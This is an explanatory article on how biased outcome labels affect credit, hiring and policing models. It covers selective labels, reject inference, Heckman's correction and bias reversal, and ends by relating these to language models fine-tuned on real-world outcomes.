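# Biased outcome labels in credit, hiring and policing models, and their lessons for language models trained on real-world outcomes

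## How a real-world outcome becomes a training label

An outcome label is a recorded real-world result, such as a repaid loan or an arrest, that engineers use to train a machine-learning model. They usually start with a table of past cases, where each row records the facts known at the time of a decision and what happened afterwards. Training adjusts the model until its predictions come close to the recorded outcomes. Lenders, employers and police forces have all built models this way. Developers now also train language models on real-world results, such as whether a forecast came true or whether a programmer kept a suggested edit.

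The outcome labels in a training set depend on people's decisions. A repayment record exists because a lender approved the loan, and an arrest record exists because a police officer was there to make the arrest. The labels can therefore differ from what the designers care about. When they differ systematically, and by more for some groups or kinds of case than for others, the gap is called label bias.

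### One loan application

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) analyzes how training labels introduce errors into the tools that support human decisions. Four of its symbols are enough to follow a case through, in this example a person's application for a small loan.

- X is what the lender has on file: income, debts, past payments.
- D is the decision, 1 for approval and 0 for refusal.
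- Y* is the true outcome, here whether this person would pay the loan back if they got it.
- Y is the recorded label, whatever ends up in the database.

If the lender approves the loan, a rule later turns the payment history into a yes or a no. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) analysed Spanish micro-loans from Monedo, an online lender, where a loan counted as bad once the customer had been delinquent for at least three consecutive months. The pair (X, Y) then becomes one row of the training table, and the next version of the model learns from it.

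If the lender refuses, the file still holds X, and D = 0, but there is no loan and so no Y. Y* is still defined, since the person either would or wouldn't have repaid, but nobody will ever find out which.

### Where Y and Y* part

The refused application is a case of selective labels, where outcomes exist only for cases that an earlier decision let through. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls meeting this problem as a consultant to a microlending company. When the company's candidate AI system would have refused someone the loan officers had approved, checking the system was easy because repayment data existed. When it would have approved someone the officers had turned down, there was no repayment data to check it against. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, points out the same gap in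 hiring, where an employer observes job performance only for the candidates it hires.

A model trained on such rows estimates P(Y* | X, D = 1), the chance of repayment given the file and given that a human approved the loan (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*). Its designers want P(Y* | X), the chance of repayment given the file alone.

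Some datasets record a missing outcome as a negative one. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) describes medical datasets in which a patient with no test result counts as healthy. The recorded label is Y = D·Y*, where D is 1 if the patient was tested and Y* is 1 if the patient is ill. (*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), a statistical treatment of the problem, uses the same product.) A recorded 0 can therefore mean "tested and healthy" or "never tested". Suppose 10% of men and 10% of women have a condition, and doctors test 80% of the men and 40% of the women, choosing at random within each sex. The data will then show 8% of men and 4% of women as ill. A model trained on the data will learn that women are half as likely as men to have the condition, and if doctors use the model to decide whom to test, women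 will get even fewer tests.

Even a complete record can measure something other than the outcome of interest. A proxy label is a recorded quantity that stands in for the true outcome, as when the developers of a crime-prediction tool use arrests in place of offences. Guerdan and colleagues list others, including loan default for creditworthiness and a supervisor's reviews for job performance. Errors in a proxy mostly add noise if they are equally common for everyone, but they do damage when they differ systematically between groups. If police watch one neighbourhood more closely than another, the same behaviour produces more arrests there, and more data of the same kind will only reinforce that difference in the model's predictions.

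Finally, Y and Y* can diverge over time through a feedback loop, in which the model's outputs affect which outcomes get recorded for its next training round. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) note in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* that predictive policing systems register crime only in the neighbourhoods that police patrol. If the predictions also determine where police patrol, they determine which neighbourhoods supply the system's next training data. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) used a mathematical model to prove that this can repeatedly send officers back to the same places regardless of the true crime rate.

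According to Pagan and colleagues, retraining on new cases creates this kind of loop only if the decision affects which cases enter the training data. They distinguish it from a loop in which the decision changes the outcome itself. For example, a lender who judges a borrower risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Some of the loops they examined reduce a bias.

### Three reasons for a missing outcome

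A gap in the last column can be harmful or harmless, depending on why it is there. Statisticians classify the reasons using a scheme that dates back to a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin, and Kozodoi and colleagues set it out for credit. D = 1 now means that the outcome is recorded. The plain examples, all about a weighing scale that sometimes fails to give a reading, come from *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, a textbook section whose title uses the usual abbreviations for the three classes.

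Outcomes are **missing completely at random** when every case has the same chance of being recorded, so P(D = 1 | X, Y*) = P(D = 1). One example is weights that go unrecorded because the scale's batteries ran out. In lending, this would require a lender to approve applications by lottery.

Outcomes are **missing at random** when P(D = 1 | X, Y*) = P(D = 1 | X), meaning that the chance that an outcome is recorded depends only on information in the file. For example, a scale might fail more often on soft surfaces than on hard ones, with the surface noted each time. Loan outcomes also meet this condition if the lender approves applicants strictly by a score computed from X.

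Outcomes are **missing not at random** when P(D = 1 | X, Y*) ≠ P(D = 1 | X). Even among cases with the same X, the chance that the outcome is recorded depends on the outcome itself, or on something correlated with it that isn't in the file. For example, a scale might fail more often on heavy objects. In lending, this happens when a staff member rejects an applicant with a good score because of a court judgment for debt that isn't in the model's data.

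The middle term, "missing at random", is misleading because the missing outcomes may follow a very regular pattern. It has confused specialists too. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, found that Rubin's definition covers only the pattern of gaps that occurred, while most later authors mean a stronger condition covering every pattern that could have occurred. The formula above states the stronger condition.

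When outcomes are missing at random, selective labels do limited harm. Among applicants with identical files, the approved and the refused would repay at the same rate, so P(Y* | X, D = 1) equals P(Y* | X) and a model trained on the approved can score the refused. This works only if some applicants with that file were approved. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that requirement is rarely safe to assume, citing New Hampshire, where defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for bail. If judges never release a group of defendants, collecting more data on released defendants does not fill the gap.

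When outcomes are missing *not* at random, the equality fails even with plenty of data. Suppose 100 applicants have identical files, and 70 of them would repay. A loan officer who is a decent judge of character interviews them all and approves 50, of whom 45 repay. The repayment rate for this file in the table is 90%, but the true rate is 70%, and among the refused it is 50%. A model trained on the table will predict 90% for the next applicant with this file, whether or not anyone has interviewed them.

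The lender can't tell from the table alone which type of missingness it faces, so it has to make an assumption about how its staff make decisions. Chen (2025), in course notes on missing data titled *Lecture 13*, splits the overall average into a part from recorded cases and a part from unrecorded ones, and observes that the second part could take any value without changing the recorded data. For the 100 applicants, the data fit any total from 45 to 95 repayers. Kozodoi and colleagues likewise note that telling the two harder types apart would require the factors that nobody recorded.

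### Why a held-out test set misses the fault

The standard way to check a trained model is to set some rows aside before training and measure its accuracy on them. This catches a model that has memorised its training rows, but it does not detect faulty labels, because the held-out rows went through the same decisions and carry the same kind of label. If refused applicants are missing from the training rows, they are missing from the test rows too, and if arrests stand in for offences in one set, they do in the other. A model that reproduces the bias perfectly therefore scores perfectly. Guerdan and colleagues conclude more generally that held-out data can test how well a model predicts the recorded label Y, but not how well Y measures the true outcome Y*, because Y* is not in the data.

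The error can be large. Kozodoi and colleagues simulated a lender that repeatedly approved applicants, waited for the outcomes and retrained its model. When the model was tested on previously accepted borrowers, it appeared that about 1.4% of the loans it picked would go bad. On a representative sample of applicants, the figure was about 21%. The outcomes in this simulation were missing at random, which is the comparatively benign case. Missingness of this kind doesn't bias the estimate for a given file, but it can still bias an average taken over a test set that lacks most of the risky applicants.

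Testing models against the recorded label can also lead a developer to pick the wrong one. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) compared two models on simulated data in which arrests depend partly on where a person lives. The model with neighbourhood among its inputs predicted arrests better, so a developer with only arrest records would have chosen it. Under some settings, however, it predicted actual criminal behaviour worse than the simpler model.

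In a medical example using real data, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three models to predict from electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) which emergency patients would need a blocked artery reopened or bypassed. Only patients whom doctors sent for catheterisation, an invasive test, had that label. Among those patients, the models scored between 0.740 and 0.770 on AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Among untested patients, they scored between 0.381 and 0.478, which is worse than chance (0.5).

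Schubert and colleagues attribute the drop to missingness *not* at random. A patient with a normal-looking trace usually gets the invasive test only if something else alarmed the doctor, such as symptoms or a blood result that the model never receives. Among tested patients, a normal trace can therefore be associated with disease, and a model can learn to treat it as a warning sign, even though the association doesn't hold among untested patients. Because the untested patients had no artery result, the team scored the models against a stand-in, major cardiac events within 30 days, and some of the drop may come from that switch. The switch probably doesn't explain all of it, since models trained on another hospital's data to find only the kinds of heart attack that show up on an ECG still scored 0.680 to 0.709.

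*The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* calls label biases "fundamentally unobservable from purely observational data". To find one, an investigator needs data from outside the dataset, such as a second measurement of the same outcome or a batch of cases approved at random.

### From labels to rewards in language models

A language model assigns probabilities to the next word or piece of a word. Developers first train it on a very large body of text and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data chosen for the behaviour they want. In supervised fine-tuning, the data are prompts paired with good responses, and each training step makes those responses a little more probable. Reinforcement learning doesn't need example responses. The model writes its own answer to a prompt, a scoring rule gives the answer a number called the reward, and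 the training step makes answers with above-average rewards more probable and those with below-average rewards less probable. The reward can be based on any outcome that a program can convert into a number. If the model gives an event probability p, and Y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the reward can be −(p − Y)², which is highest when the forecast was both confident and right. For a code edit, the reward might be 1 if the programmer keeps it and 0 otherwise. An outcome-trained language model is one fine-tuned on results observed in the world after it acted or made a prediction.

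Developers also get rewards from people they pay to rate or compare answers, and those ratings go wrong in fewer ways. The developer decides which answers the raters see, so any answer can get a label. Guerdan and colleagues therefore class annotators' ratings among labels that the decision under study does not influence. Selective labels are not a concern here, but a rating is still a proxy, because a rater's verdict that a comment is toxic may differ from what the designers mean by toxic. A real-world outcome exists only if somebody acts on the answer, for example by running the code or clicking the link, and the developer doesn't see what the model's other possible answers would have led to. In the notation, X is the prompt and D covers both the answer the model gave and what the user did with it, which makes D more complicated than a lender's yes or no. Guerdan and colleagues left generative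 models and reinforcement learning outside their framework, so using their symbols here extends it.

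## Credit scoring: repayment is known only for approved borrowers

A credit scorecard is a model that estimates an applicant's chance of default from their loan application. A lender builds one from its past loans, uses it to approve or reject new applicants, and then builds the next scorecard from the repayment records of those it approved. The rejected applicants are missing from the data each time. Credit specialists use the term "reject inference" for methods of estimating how those applicants would have repaid, and they have argued since at least the early 1990s about whether these methods work.

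### The acceptance cycle

Most applicants can be missing from the repayment data. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 390,644 applications from 2012 to the American online lender LendingClub, which rejected 337,277 of them. About 46% of the applications had a credit score below 660, and none of those became a loan. The 53,367 loans available to train a scorecard therefore provide no direct evidence about whether applicants in that range would repay.

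The cycle can also mislead a lender about people it does approve. Suppose 1,000 applicants have thin credit files, meaning few loans or few years of history, and the scorecard gives them all the same score. Of these, 600 have a stable job, and 90% of that group would repay. Only 50% of the other 400 would. The loan officer learns about the jobs in interviews, but nobody enters them in the data. The officer approves only the 600, so the training table contains 540 repaid loans and 60 defaults. The next scorecard therefore estimates that 90% of people with thin files repay, when the rate for all 1,000 applicants would be (540 + 200)/1,000, or 74%.

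The 90% repayment estimate does no harm while the officer still interviews applicants, because it is correct for the people the officer approves. When the lender drops the interviews and relies on the scorecard alone, it lends to all 1,000 applicants, expecting 100 defaults, and gets 260.

When a scorecard wrongly approves borrowers, their defaults go into the next training table. But if it wrongly puts a group below the cut-off, the mistake can last indefinitely, because the lender makes them no loans and so gets no repayment data that could reveal it. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that retraining only on accepted cases can settle on a model arbitrarily far from the one that retraining on everyone's outcomes would reach, even if the lender's decisions have no effect on how anyone behaves.

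### A simulated lender and a real one

In the simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, each round brought 100 new applicants, 70 of them bad risks. The lender approved 15 of the first 100 using one strongly predictive feature, similar to a credit bureau score, and trained a scorecard on those 15. It then used the scorecard to pick 15 of the next 100, added their outcomes to the training data and retrained. The simulation ran for 500 rounds. The scorecards were gradient-boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees.

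The cycle made the scorecard somewhat worse, but most of the gap between the estimated bad rate of 1.4% and the actual 21% is measurement error. The team also trained an "oracle" scorecard on every applicant, including the rejected ones, and its bad rate was only about six percentage points lower. Even a lender with complete data would therefore have seen roughly 15% of its loans go bad, because the features don't separate applicants who repay from those who default any better than that.

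Monedo, the online lender behind the Spanish micro-loan data, also had repayment records for some people it would normally have refused. Between 2013 and 2019 it scored and approved 39,579 applications, scored and rejected 18,047, and approved another 1,967 at random, without scoring them. Of the loans approved by score, 39% went bad, compared with 66% of those approved at random.

Kozodoi and colleagues used the random sample to test several ways of estimating a scorecard's accuracy. Their own proposal, Bayesian evaluation, adds rejected applicants to the test set with simulated outcomes. The lender randomly labels each rejected applicant "good" or "bad", using an existing scorecard's default probability as the chance of "bad", and then calculates accuracy over accepted and rejected applicants together. The estimate is the average over many repetitions with fresh draws.

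When the team tested on accepted borrowers only, the estimated AUC (also called AUROC) was typically off by 0.123. Including the rejected applicants cut the typical error to 0.011, and cut the error in the estimated bad rate from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3. Giving extra weight to accepted borrowers who resembled rejected ones barely helped, and it slightly increased the AUC error, to 0.128.

Invented labels can help this much, even though their probabilities come from a scorecard with the same blind spot, because even a crude guess about the missing risky applicants is better than leaving them out. The method depends on the old scores being roughly right. For the 400 thin-file applicants without a stable job, the scorecard would give a default probability of 10% when the truth is 50%. In the simulation, where every approval followed the scorecard, Bayesian evaluation cut the error in the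 bad rate by only about half, from 0.201 to 0.093. Its estimates got worse when the simulated staff overrode the scorecard using a hidden feature, but they were still closer to the truth than estimates from accepted borrowers alone.

### Guessing how the rejected would have repaid

In the second experiment on the Monedo data, the team corrected the training table in various ways, fitted a scorecard to each version, and tested all the scorecards on the randomly approved loans.

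The crudest correction labels every applicant rejected under the old scorecard as bad, even though many of them would have repaid. A slightly better correction uses the credit bureau's rating, labeling rejected applicants with the top grades as good and those with the bottom grade as bad.

In **hard cutoff** augmentation, the lender trains a scorecard on accepted borrowers and uses it to score the rejected applicants. The lender labels these applicants as bad if their predicted chance of default exceeds a threshold, which was 0.5 at Monedo, and labels the rest as good. It then retrains the scorecard on both groups. The method's weakness is that it trains the new scorecard on the old one's predictions as if they were observed outcomes. In the thin-file example, all 400 rejected applicants would be labeled good.

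In **parceling**, the lender sorts rejected applicants into bands by score and looks up the default rate among accepted borrowers in the same band. If 20% of the accepted borrowers defaulted and the band holds 200 rejected applicants, the lender picks 40 of them at random and labels them bad. It can also multiply the rate, since applicants may have been rejected for reasons the score doesn't capture. The right multiplier for the thin-file applicants would be five, because half of the rejected would default compared with a tenth of the accepted, but the lender can't learn this from its data. Kozodoi and colleagues tried multipliers of one, two and three, and selected a multiplier of one by tuning, which treats rejected applicants as no riskier than accepted borrowers in the same band.

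**Bias-aware self-learning**, the team's own method, extends the one in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019). It first discards the rejected applicants who look least like accepted applicants, because a model's guesses about them are mostly extrapolation. Then it takes a random 30% of the rest and scores them with a simple logistic regression, which is less prone to extreme predictions than boosted trees. It labels only the safest-looking 1% as good and the riskiest-looking 2% as bad, adds them to the training data, and fits a boosted-tree scorecard. It repeats this process for up to five rounds, stopping early if Bayesian evaluation shows no improvement.

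Heckman's method differs from the others in that it models the approval decision itself, and it needs a longer explanation. These are the results for all the methods on the randomly approved loans.

| Treatment of rejected applicants | AUC | Bad rate among approved |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label all as bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Label by bureau rating | 0.798 | 25.1% |
| Hard cutoff | 0.803 | 24.6% |
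| Parceling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Reweight accepted borrowers | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Heckman, bivariate probit | 0.744 | 30.2% |
| Heckman, two-step with boosted trees | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

It is hard to improve on a model that ignores rejected applicants. Several traditional corrections gained about half a point of AUC, but some of them raised the bad rate. Self-learning gained nearly two points and cut the bad rate by 1.8 percentage points.

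Self-learning seems to work because it labels only a few of the rejected applicants. In the simulation, methods that labelled every rejected applicant produced training data whose inputs matched the applicant population almost perfectly, but the wrong labels cancelled much of the benefit. The best versions of self-learning labelled between about 3% and 9% of rejected applicants and left most of the mismatch with the applicant population in place.

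*Combating Sampling Bias* provides some further support, reporting that a related self-training method, which its team deployed, could raise loan approvals by up to 8.8% at a similar default rate. But the gains depend on how selective the lender is. In Kozodoi and colleagues' simulation, where 30% of applicants were good risks, self-learning stopped helping once the lender approved more than about a fifth of applicants.

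If a lender has unfairly rejected too many people from one group, any method that invents labels for rejected applicants may also pass that unfairness on to the new scorecard and amplify it. *Reject Inference*, a conference abstract, addresses this concern using LendingClub data.

### Why Heckman's correction failed at Monedo

The economist James Heckman published his correction in 1979 for data where hidden factors affect who gets into the sample. Suppose a lender approves an application when z + u > 0. Here z is a score computed from the file, and u is everything else that swayed the decision, which the method assumes to follow a standard normal distribution. Among approved applicants with a given z, the average of u is

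λ(z) = φ(z)/Φ(z),

where φ is the normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. This quantity, the inverse Mills ratio, is large when z is low. In other words, somebody approved in spite of a poor file must have had something else going for them.

The first step fits a probit model (a regression for yes-or-no outcomes that assumes normally distributed errors) to past approval decisions and uses it to calculate λ for each borrower. The second step fits the repayment model with λ as an additional input. If the hidden factors that helped people get approved also make them more likely to repay, the λ term accounts for that advantage, and the rest of the model describes unvetted applicants. The bivariate probit in the table is a later variant that estimates approval and repayment together.

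Heckman designed his method for problems like the thin-file example, but it would still fail on this one. All 1,000 applicants have the same file and therefore the same λ, so the lender can't separate the effect of λ from the base rate of repayment. To separate the two, the lender would need something that shifts approvals without affecting repayment, such as one loan officer who is stricter than another.

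Automated approval poses a more basic obstacle. If the scorecard makes every decision, u is zero and λ has nothing to capture. Banasik and Crook (2007) go through the possible cases in *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection*. Suppose the old scorecard used court judgments for debt and the new one can't. The outcomes are then missing not at random for the new model, but Heckman's approach doesn't help if the lender always followed the old scorecard. It can help only where staff overrode the score for reasons that are related to repayment and missing from the new model.

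When a scorecard is accurate, its approvals correlate closely with whether applicants will repay, and Kozodoi and colleagues attribute the poor results of Heckman's method to this correlation. In their simulation, the method beat self-learning only when staff overrode more than about 20% of decisions. Monedo's approvals were fully automated, so staff overrode none.

The bivariate probit that scored 0.744, however, is a linear model using 65 of the 2,409 features, while its competitors were boosted trees. When the team kept the probit for approvals but switched to boosted trees for repayment, AUC rose to 0.803. So most of the deficit probably came from the linear model, and the correction itself neither helped nor hurt much.

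Another statistical tool for outcomes that are missing not at random is the shadow variable. In credit scoring, this is a recorded fact that predicts repayment but is unrelated to the approval decision once the applicant's other recorded facts and repayment itself are taken into account. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, reanalysed a published credit-scoring study and a much larger second case and found no usable shadow variable in either. This is almost inevitable, because a lender trying to predict repayment will use any recorded fact that predicts it.

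### Why better evaluation was worth more than better training

Kozodoi and colleagues also estimated the effect on profit, assuming an average loan of $375, average interest of 17.33% and a loss of half the amount owed on each default. Self-learning added $2.97 of profit per loan. Using Bayesian evaluation to choose what share of applicants to approve added $29.27.

The second figure is hard to reconcile with the same analysis's maximum gain of 5.67 cents per dollar lent, or about $21 on a $375 loan. The corresponding maximum for self-learning was 2.07 cents. Evaluation yields the larger gain on either set of numbers, but the tenfold ratio may not be accurate.

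A scorecard trained only on accepted borrowers still ranks most applicants in about the right order, so better training mainly changes which borderline applicants are approved. The lender uses the estimated bad rate, the share of loans expected to fail, to decide how far down the ranking to lend. A lender that expects 1% of its loans to fail when the real figure is 21% will approve far too many people, however good the ranking is.

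Banasik and Crook's results, from a different lender and much simpler models, support the same conclusion. This lender occasionally accepted almost every applicant to collect complete data, and recorded which ones it would normally have refused. The 12,208 applicants came from England, Wales and Scotland.

About two-thirds of applicants met the provider's usual standard. A scorecard trained only on this group predicted repayment among all applicants as well as one trained on all of them, so no correction was needed. Nearly 30% of the group defaulted, so the scorecard had plenty of defaults to learn from.

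The researchers therefore simulated a stricter lender. They built an approval model on the Scottish applicants, used it to rank the English and Welsh ones, and trained a scorecard on only the top fifth. That scorecard classified 70.20% of all applicants correctly, compared with 73.68% for a scorecard trained on everyone and 66.6% for predicting that everyone repays. Moving the cut-off so that the predicted number of good applicants matched the actual number recovered 2.36 of the 3.48 points lost. This adjustment requires only an estimate of what share of all applicants would repay, not which ones.

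Reject inference recovered none of the loss. Weighting accepted borrowers to stand in for rejected ones lowered the score to 69.24%. The bivariate probit scored 69.77%, against 70.11% for a plain probit, and combining it with the weights gave 56.80%, well below the result of approving everyone. Banasik and Crook attributed the weighting problem to the small group of accepted applicants who stood in for the rejected ones. Their approval model predicted that the lender would reject only 167 of the accepted applicants, and those 167 had to represent all 5,157 who were actually rejected. The 167 also repaid at rates not remarkably different from those of other accepted borrowers, so giving them more weight added little information about bad risks. Banasik and Crook concluded that both techniques "appear to provide negligible benefit".

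This is broadly consistent with the Monedo results, where reweighting and Heckman's method also gained almost nothing. Banasik and Crook did not test anything like self-learning. In both datasets, knowing the overall bad rate among applicants helped more. Lenders can learn this rate directly by approving a few applicants at random, as Monedo did and as Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) recommend.

### When the file itself says too little

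Even with every missing outcome filled in, the scorecard in the thin-file example would be nearly useless. It would learn the correct repayment rate, 74%, but it would give all 1,000 people that same number. The lender could approve everyone and take 260 defaults, or reject everyone and turn away 740 people who would have repaid. To distinguish between applicants, the scorecard needs data on who has a stable job, which is an input and can't be supplied by adding more labels.

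Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, measured how much this matters in American mortgage lending. They linked the credit records of 50 million anonymised consumers to mortgage data and to a marketing dataset that let them estimate race and ethnicity. They judged the risk of people refused a mortgage by their other debts, such as credit cards and car loans, and counted anyone who fell at least 90 days behind within two years as having defaulted. Lenders use similar substitutes when they build scorecards. Barakova, Glennon and Palvia, in *Sample selection bias in acquisition credit scoring models*, evaluated that practice on a national sample and found that ignoring rejected applicants significantly affects forecast accuracy.

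VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, was less accurate for some groups even when outcomes were available for both accepted and rejected applicants. Its AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for applicants in the bottom quarter of incomes than for the rest.

The gap could come from a badly fitted model, such as one that mostly reflects the majority's behaviour. Blattner and Nelson tested this by building their own scorecards, first with a separate model for each group and then with training data reweighted so that the groups counted equally. Neither approach changed the gap much.

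Differences in the contents of the files, including whether a person had ever held a mortgage, explained more of the accuracy gap, roughly half. The score's AUC was 0.72 among people with one or two credit accounts and 0.85 among people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two. They were also more likely to have a past default on record, and the score is less accurate at distinguishing among people with a past default.

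The remaining half was concentrated among people with no past defaults. Adding records of payday loans, which ordinary credit bureaus often lack, did not reduce it. Blattner and Nelson suspect that less stable incomes make a first default harder to predict for these groups, but their evidence is only suggestive.

They also estimated the cost of the noise, using a model of how mortgage lenders decide. The model required knowing how often applicants just below the approval line would have repaid. They inferred this from the rise in lending by American banks shortly before regulators examine their record of serving local communities, since that rise is unrelated to the applicants themselves. The same method would work in the thin-file example. If the officer relaxed the rules for a month and approved 100 of the people without a stable job, 50 would repay, and the overall repayment rate would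 fall from 90% to 84%. The lender could work out from that fall that the extra 100 repaid at a rate of 50%.

By this estimate, the standard deviation of the noise in credit scores is 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for other applicants. Making the scores equally precise would reduce the gap in approval rates by up to about half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants would go to people whose rejections were inefficient, meaning that lending to them already made economic sense.

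More precise scores would require fuller credit files, but a person who is refused a loan doesn't build up a repayment history. Their file stays thin, so their next score is noisy too. Blattner and Nelson suggest calling this persistence "credit score hysteresis".

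## Hiring and lending models trained on earlier human decisions

Employers face the same gap as lenders, since they see job performance only for the people they hire. Many avoid it by training a model to predict whether the company would have hired an applicant, rather than how well the applicant would do the job. Every past applicant was either hired or rejected, so no labels are missing. However, these labels reflect the recruiter's behaviour as well as the applicant.

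In the notation used earlier, a decision label sets Y = D, which is 1 if the person was hired and 0 if not. A performance label records Y*, how well the person did in the job, and is missing for everyone the company turned down. Both come from what people loosely call "historical hiring data", but training on them can shift a model's predictions in opposite directions.

### Two groups and three labels

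Suppose applicants come from two equally large groups, A and B, and quality in each group is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Recruiters judge quality accurately at interview, but they hire everyone above 50 from group A and only those above 80 from group B. The only useful information in the file given to the model is the applicant's group.

The company hires 50% of group A and 20% of group B. A model trained on these hiring decisions learns those two rates and repeats the recruiters' double standard. A model trained instead on performance among the hires ranks every applicant from B above every applicant from A, because hires from B range from 80 to 100 and average 90, while hires from A range from 50 to 100 and average 75.

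Another label, the hybrid D·Y*, gives a zero to everyone the company didn't hire, just as some medical datasets count untested patients as healthy. Group A's average is then half of 75, or 37.5, and group B's is a fifth of 90, or 18.

| Training label | Group A | Group B | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired or not | 50% | 20% | A |
| Performance, hires only | 75 | 90 | B |
| Performance, zero if not hired | 37.5 | 18 | A |
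| True average quality | 50 | 50 | Neither |

Rambachan and Roth (2020) proved a general version of this in *Bias In, Bias Out?*. The common belief that a model trained on biased people's decisions must inherit their bias holds when the label is the decision itself or the hybrid label. When the label is performance among hires, the more biased the recruiters are against a group, the more the model favours that group, an effect Rambachan and Roth call "bias reversal".

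In the proof, recruiters hire a member of the disfavoured group when expected quality, given everything they know, reaches c + τ, where c is the normal bar and τ is the extra hurdle. Average performance among hires with a given file equals the average for everyone with that file plus whatever the recruiters' private information adds for those who cleared the bar. Raising τ increases the second term and doesn't change the first. In the example, as the bar t rises, the average among hires, (100 + t)/2, rises, while the share hired, 1 − t/100, and the hybrid average, (10,000 − t²)/200, both fall.

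The theorem compares the same group under more and less biased recruiters. In the example, the disfavoured group ends up ahead because both groups have the same spread of quality, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this result.

It also depends on several assumptions, most importantly that recruiters know something useful that the file leaves out. If they had picked at random within each group, hires from both groups would average 50. If the file had included a direct measure of quality, such as a test score, two people with the same score would perform equally well whatever their group, so there would be no group difference to reverse.

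Group B's advantage also depends on fair performance reviews. If supervisors mark down hires from group B by 15 points, the hires' average falls from 90 to 75 and the advantage disappears. A bigger markdown puts group B behind. The model must also be given each applicant's group or be able to infer it from the file. When it can infer the group only partly, the gap between groups can move in either direction. Rambachan and Roth model discrimination as a higher bar for one group, and note that stereotypes, or noisier judgements about one group, might lead to different results.

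Bias reversal does not make a model fair. The performance model overrates group A by 25 points and group B by 40, so an employer who followed it would wrongly turn away good applicants from A. Bias reversal also works against a group that recruiters have helped, because if an employer sets a lower bar for the group as affirmative action, its hires from that group will perform worse on average and the model will score later applicants from it lower.

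Rambachan and Roth illustrated the theory with police searches from New York's stop-and-frisk programme between 2008 and 2013. In this setting, officers discriminate by searching Black pedestrians on weaker suspicion, which produces extra labels for that group. These officers find contraband on a smaller share of the Black pedestrians they search, so a model trained on the searches predicts lower risk for them.

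The researchers took stops that had ended in a search and simulated biased officers by hiding the search results for people whose predicted risk fell below a threshold, which was lower for African Americans. They also withheld the officers' stated reasons for each stop from the final models, to represent information that only the officers had. As the simulated bias increased, the model trained on search results placed fewer African Americans in the riskier half, while models trained on the decision to search or on the hybrid label placed more there. Because the simulated officers were made to follow the theory's decision rule, the simulation shows that the effect can appear in realistic records, but not that real officers behave this way.

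### What is known about Amazon's résumé tool

The best-known biased hiring model, Amazon's, is hard to classify because the public account leaves out which label its developers used. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters investigation, relied on five people familiar with the project. Amazon began building the tool in 2014, and a team in Edinburgh that grew to about a dozen people created 500 models for particular job functions and locations. The models recognized some 50,000 terms from past applicants' résumés, and the tool scored candidates from one to five stars.

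By 2015 Amazon had realised that its tool's scores for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The tool penalised résumés that included the word "women's", as in the name of a women's chess club, and downgraded graduates of two all-women's colleges. Amazon edited the models to treat these terms neutrally, but they could still have sorted candidates in other discriminatory ways. The company had disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

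Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied solely on them, and Amazon did not dispute that they had looked. The investigation did not identify any woman who lost a job because of the tool.

Dastin reported that Amazon's recruiting models learned from patterns in résumés submitted over ten years, most of them from men. Axios' *Amazon's AI recruiter favored men* (2018) gave what became the usual explanation, that a machine emulating human behaviour had become as prejudiced as the people it replaced. This would follow if the models predicted whom Amazon hired and its recruiters had favoured men, but Dastin reported neither.

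A male majority among applicants doesn't explain the penalty by itself. Suppose 900 men and 100 women with similar qualifications apply, and the company hires 10% of each. A model trained to predict hiring would learn the same rate for both and wouldn't penalize the word "women's". It would penalize the word if the company had hired women at a lower rate. A penalty could also arise if the engineers had trained the models to look for résumés like those of past employees, because words rare in those résumés would then count against an applicant.

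Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, propose another explanation, in which the labels could have been accurate. Suppose performance depends on a skill that the résumé terms don't capture, and more of the men than the women in the applicant pool have it. A model can't observe the skill, so it uses signs of gender to predict it. It then marks down a woman who has the skill because other women in the pool lack it.

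The researchers found signs of this effect in 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20, and the researchers treated those scores as the truth. They converted the application documents into embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise a text) and trained a model to predict the scores. Then they used language models to create a male and a female version of each application by changing names, pronouns and similar cues.

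The model scored the male versions 0.64 points lower on average (±0.56). When the researchers trained models on a broader set of features, including some about past academic performance that the embeddings had captured poorly, the gap almost disappeared. So the officers' scores probably weren't biased against men, and the original model was using gender in place of missing information.

The researchers then added label bias deliberately, raising men's training scores by an average of b points and lowering women's by the same amount. The gap between the male and female versions should then be

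−0.64 + 2b × 0.91,

where 0.91 measures how strongly the changed cues shifted the model's estimate of the applicant's gender. With b at 2.5, the formula gives men an advantage of about 3.9 points. The share of women in the model's top fifth fell to effectively zero.

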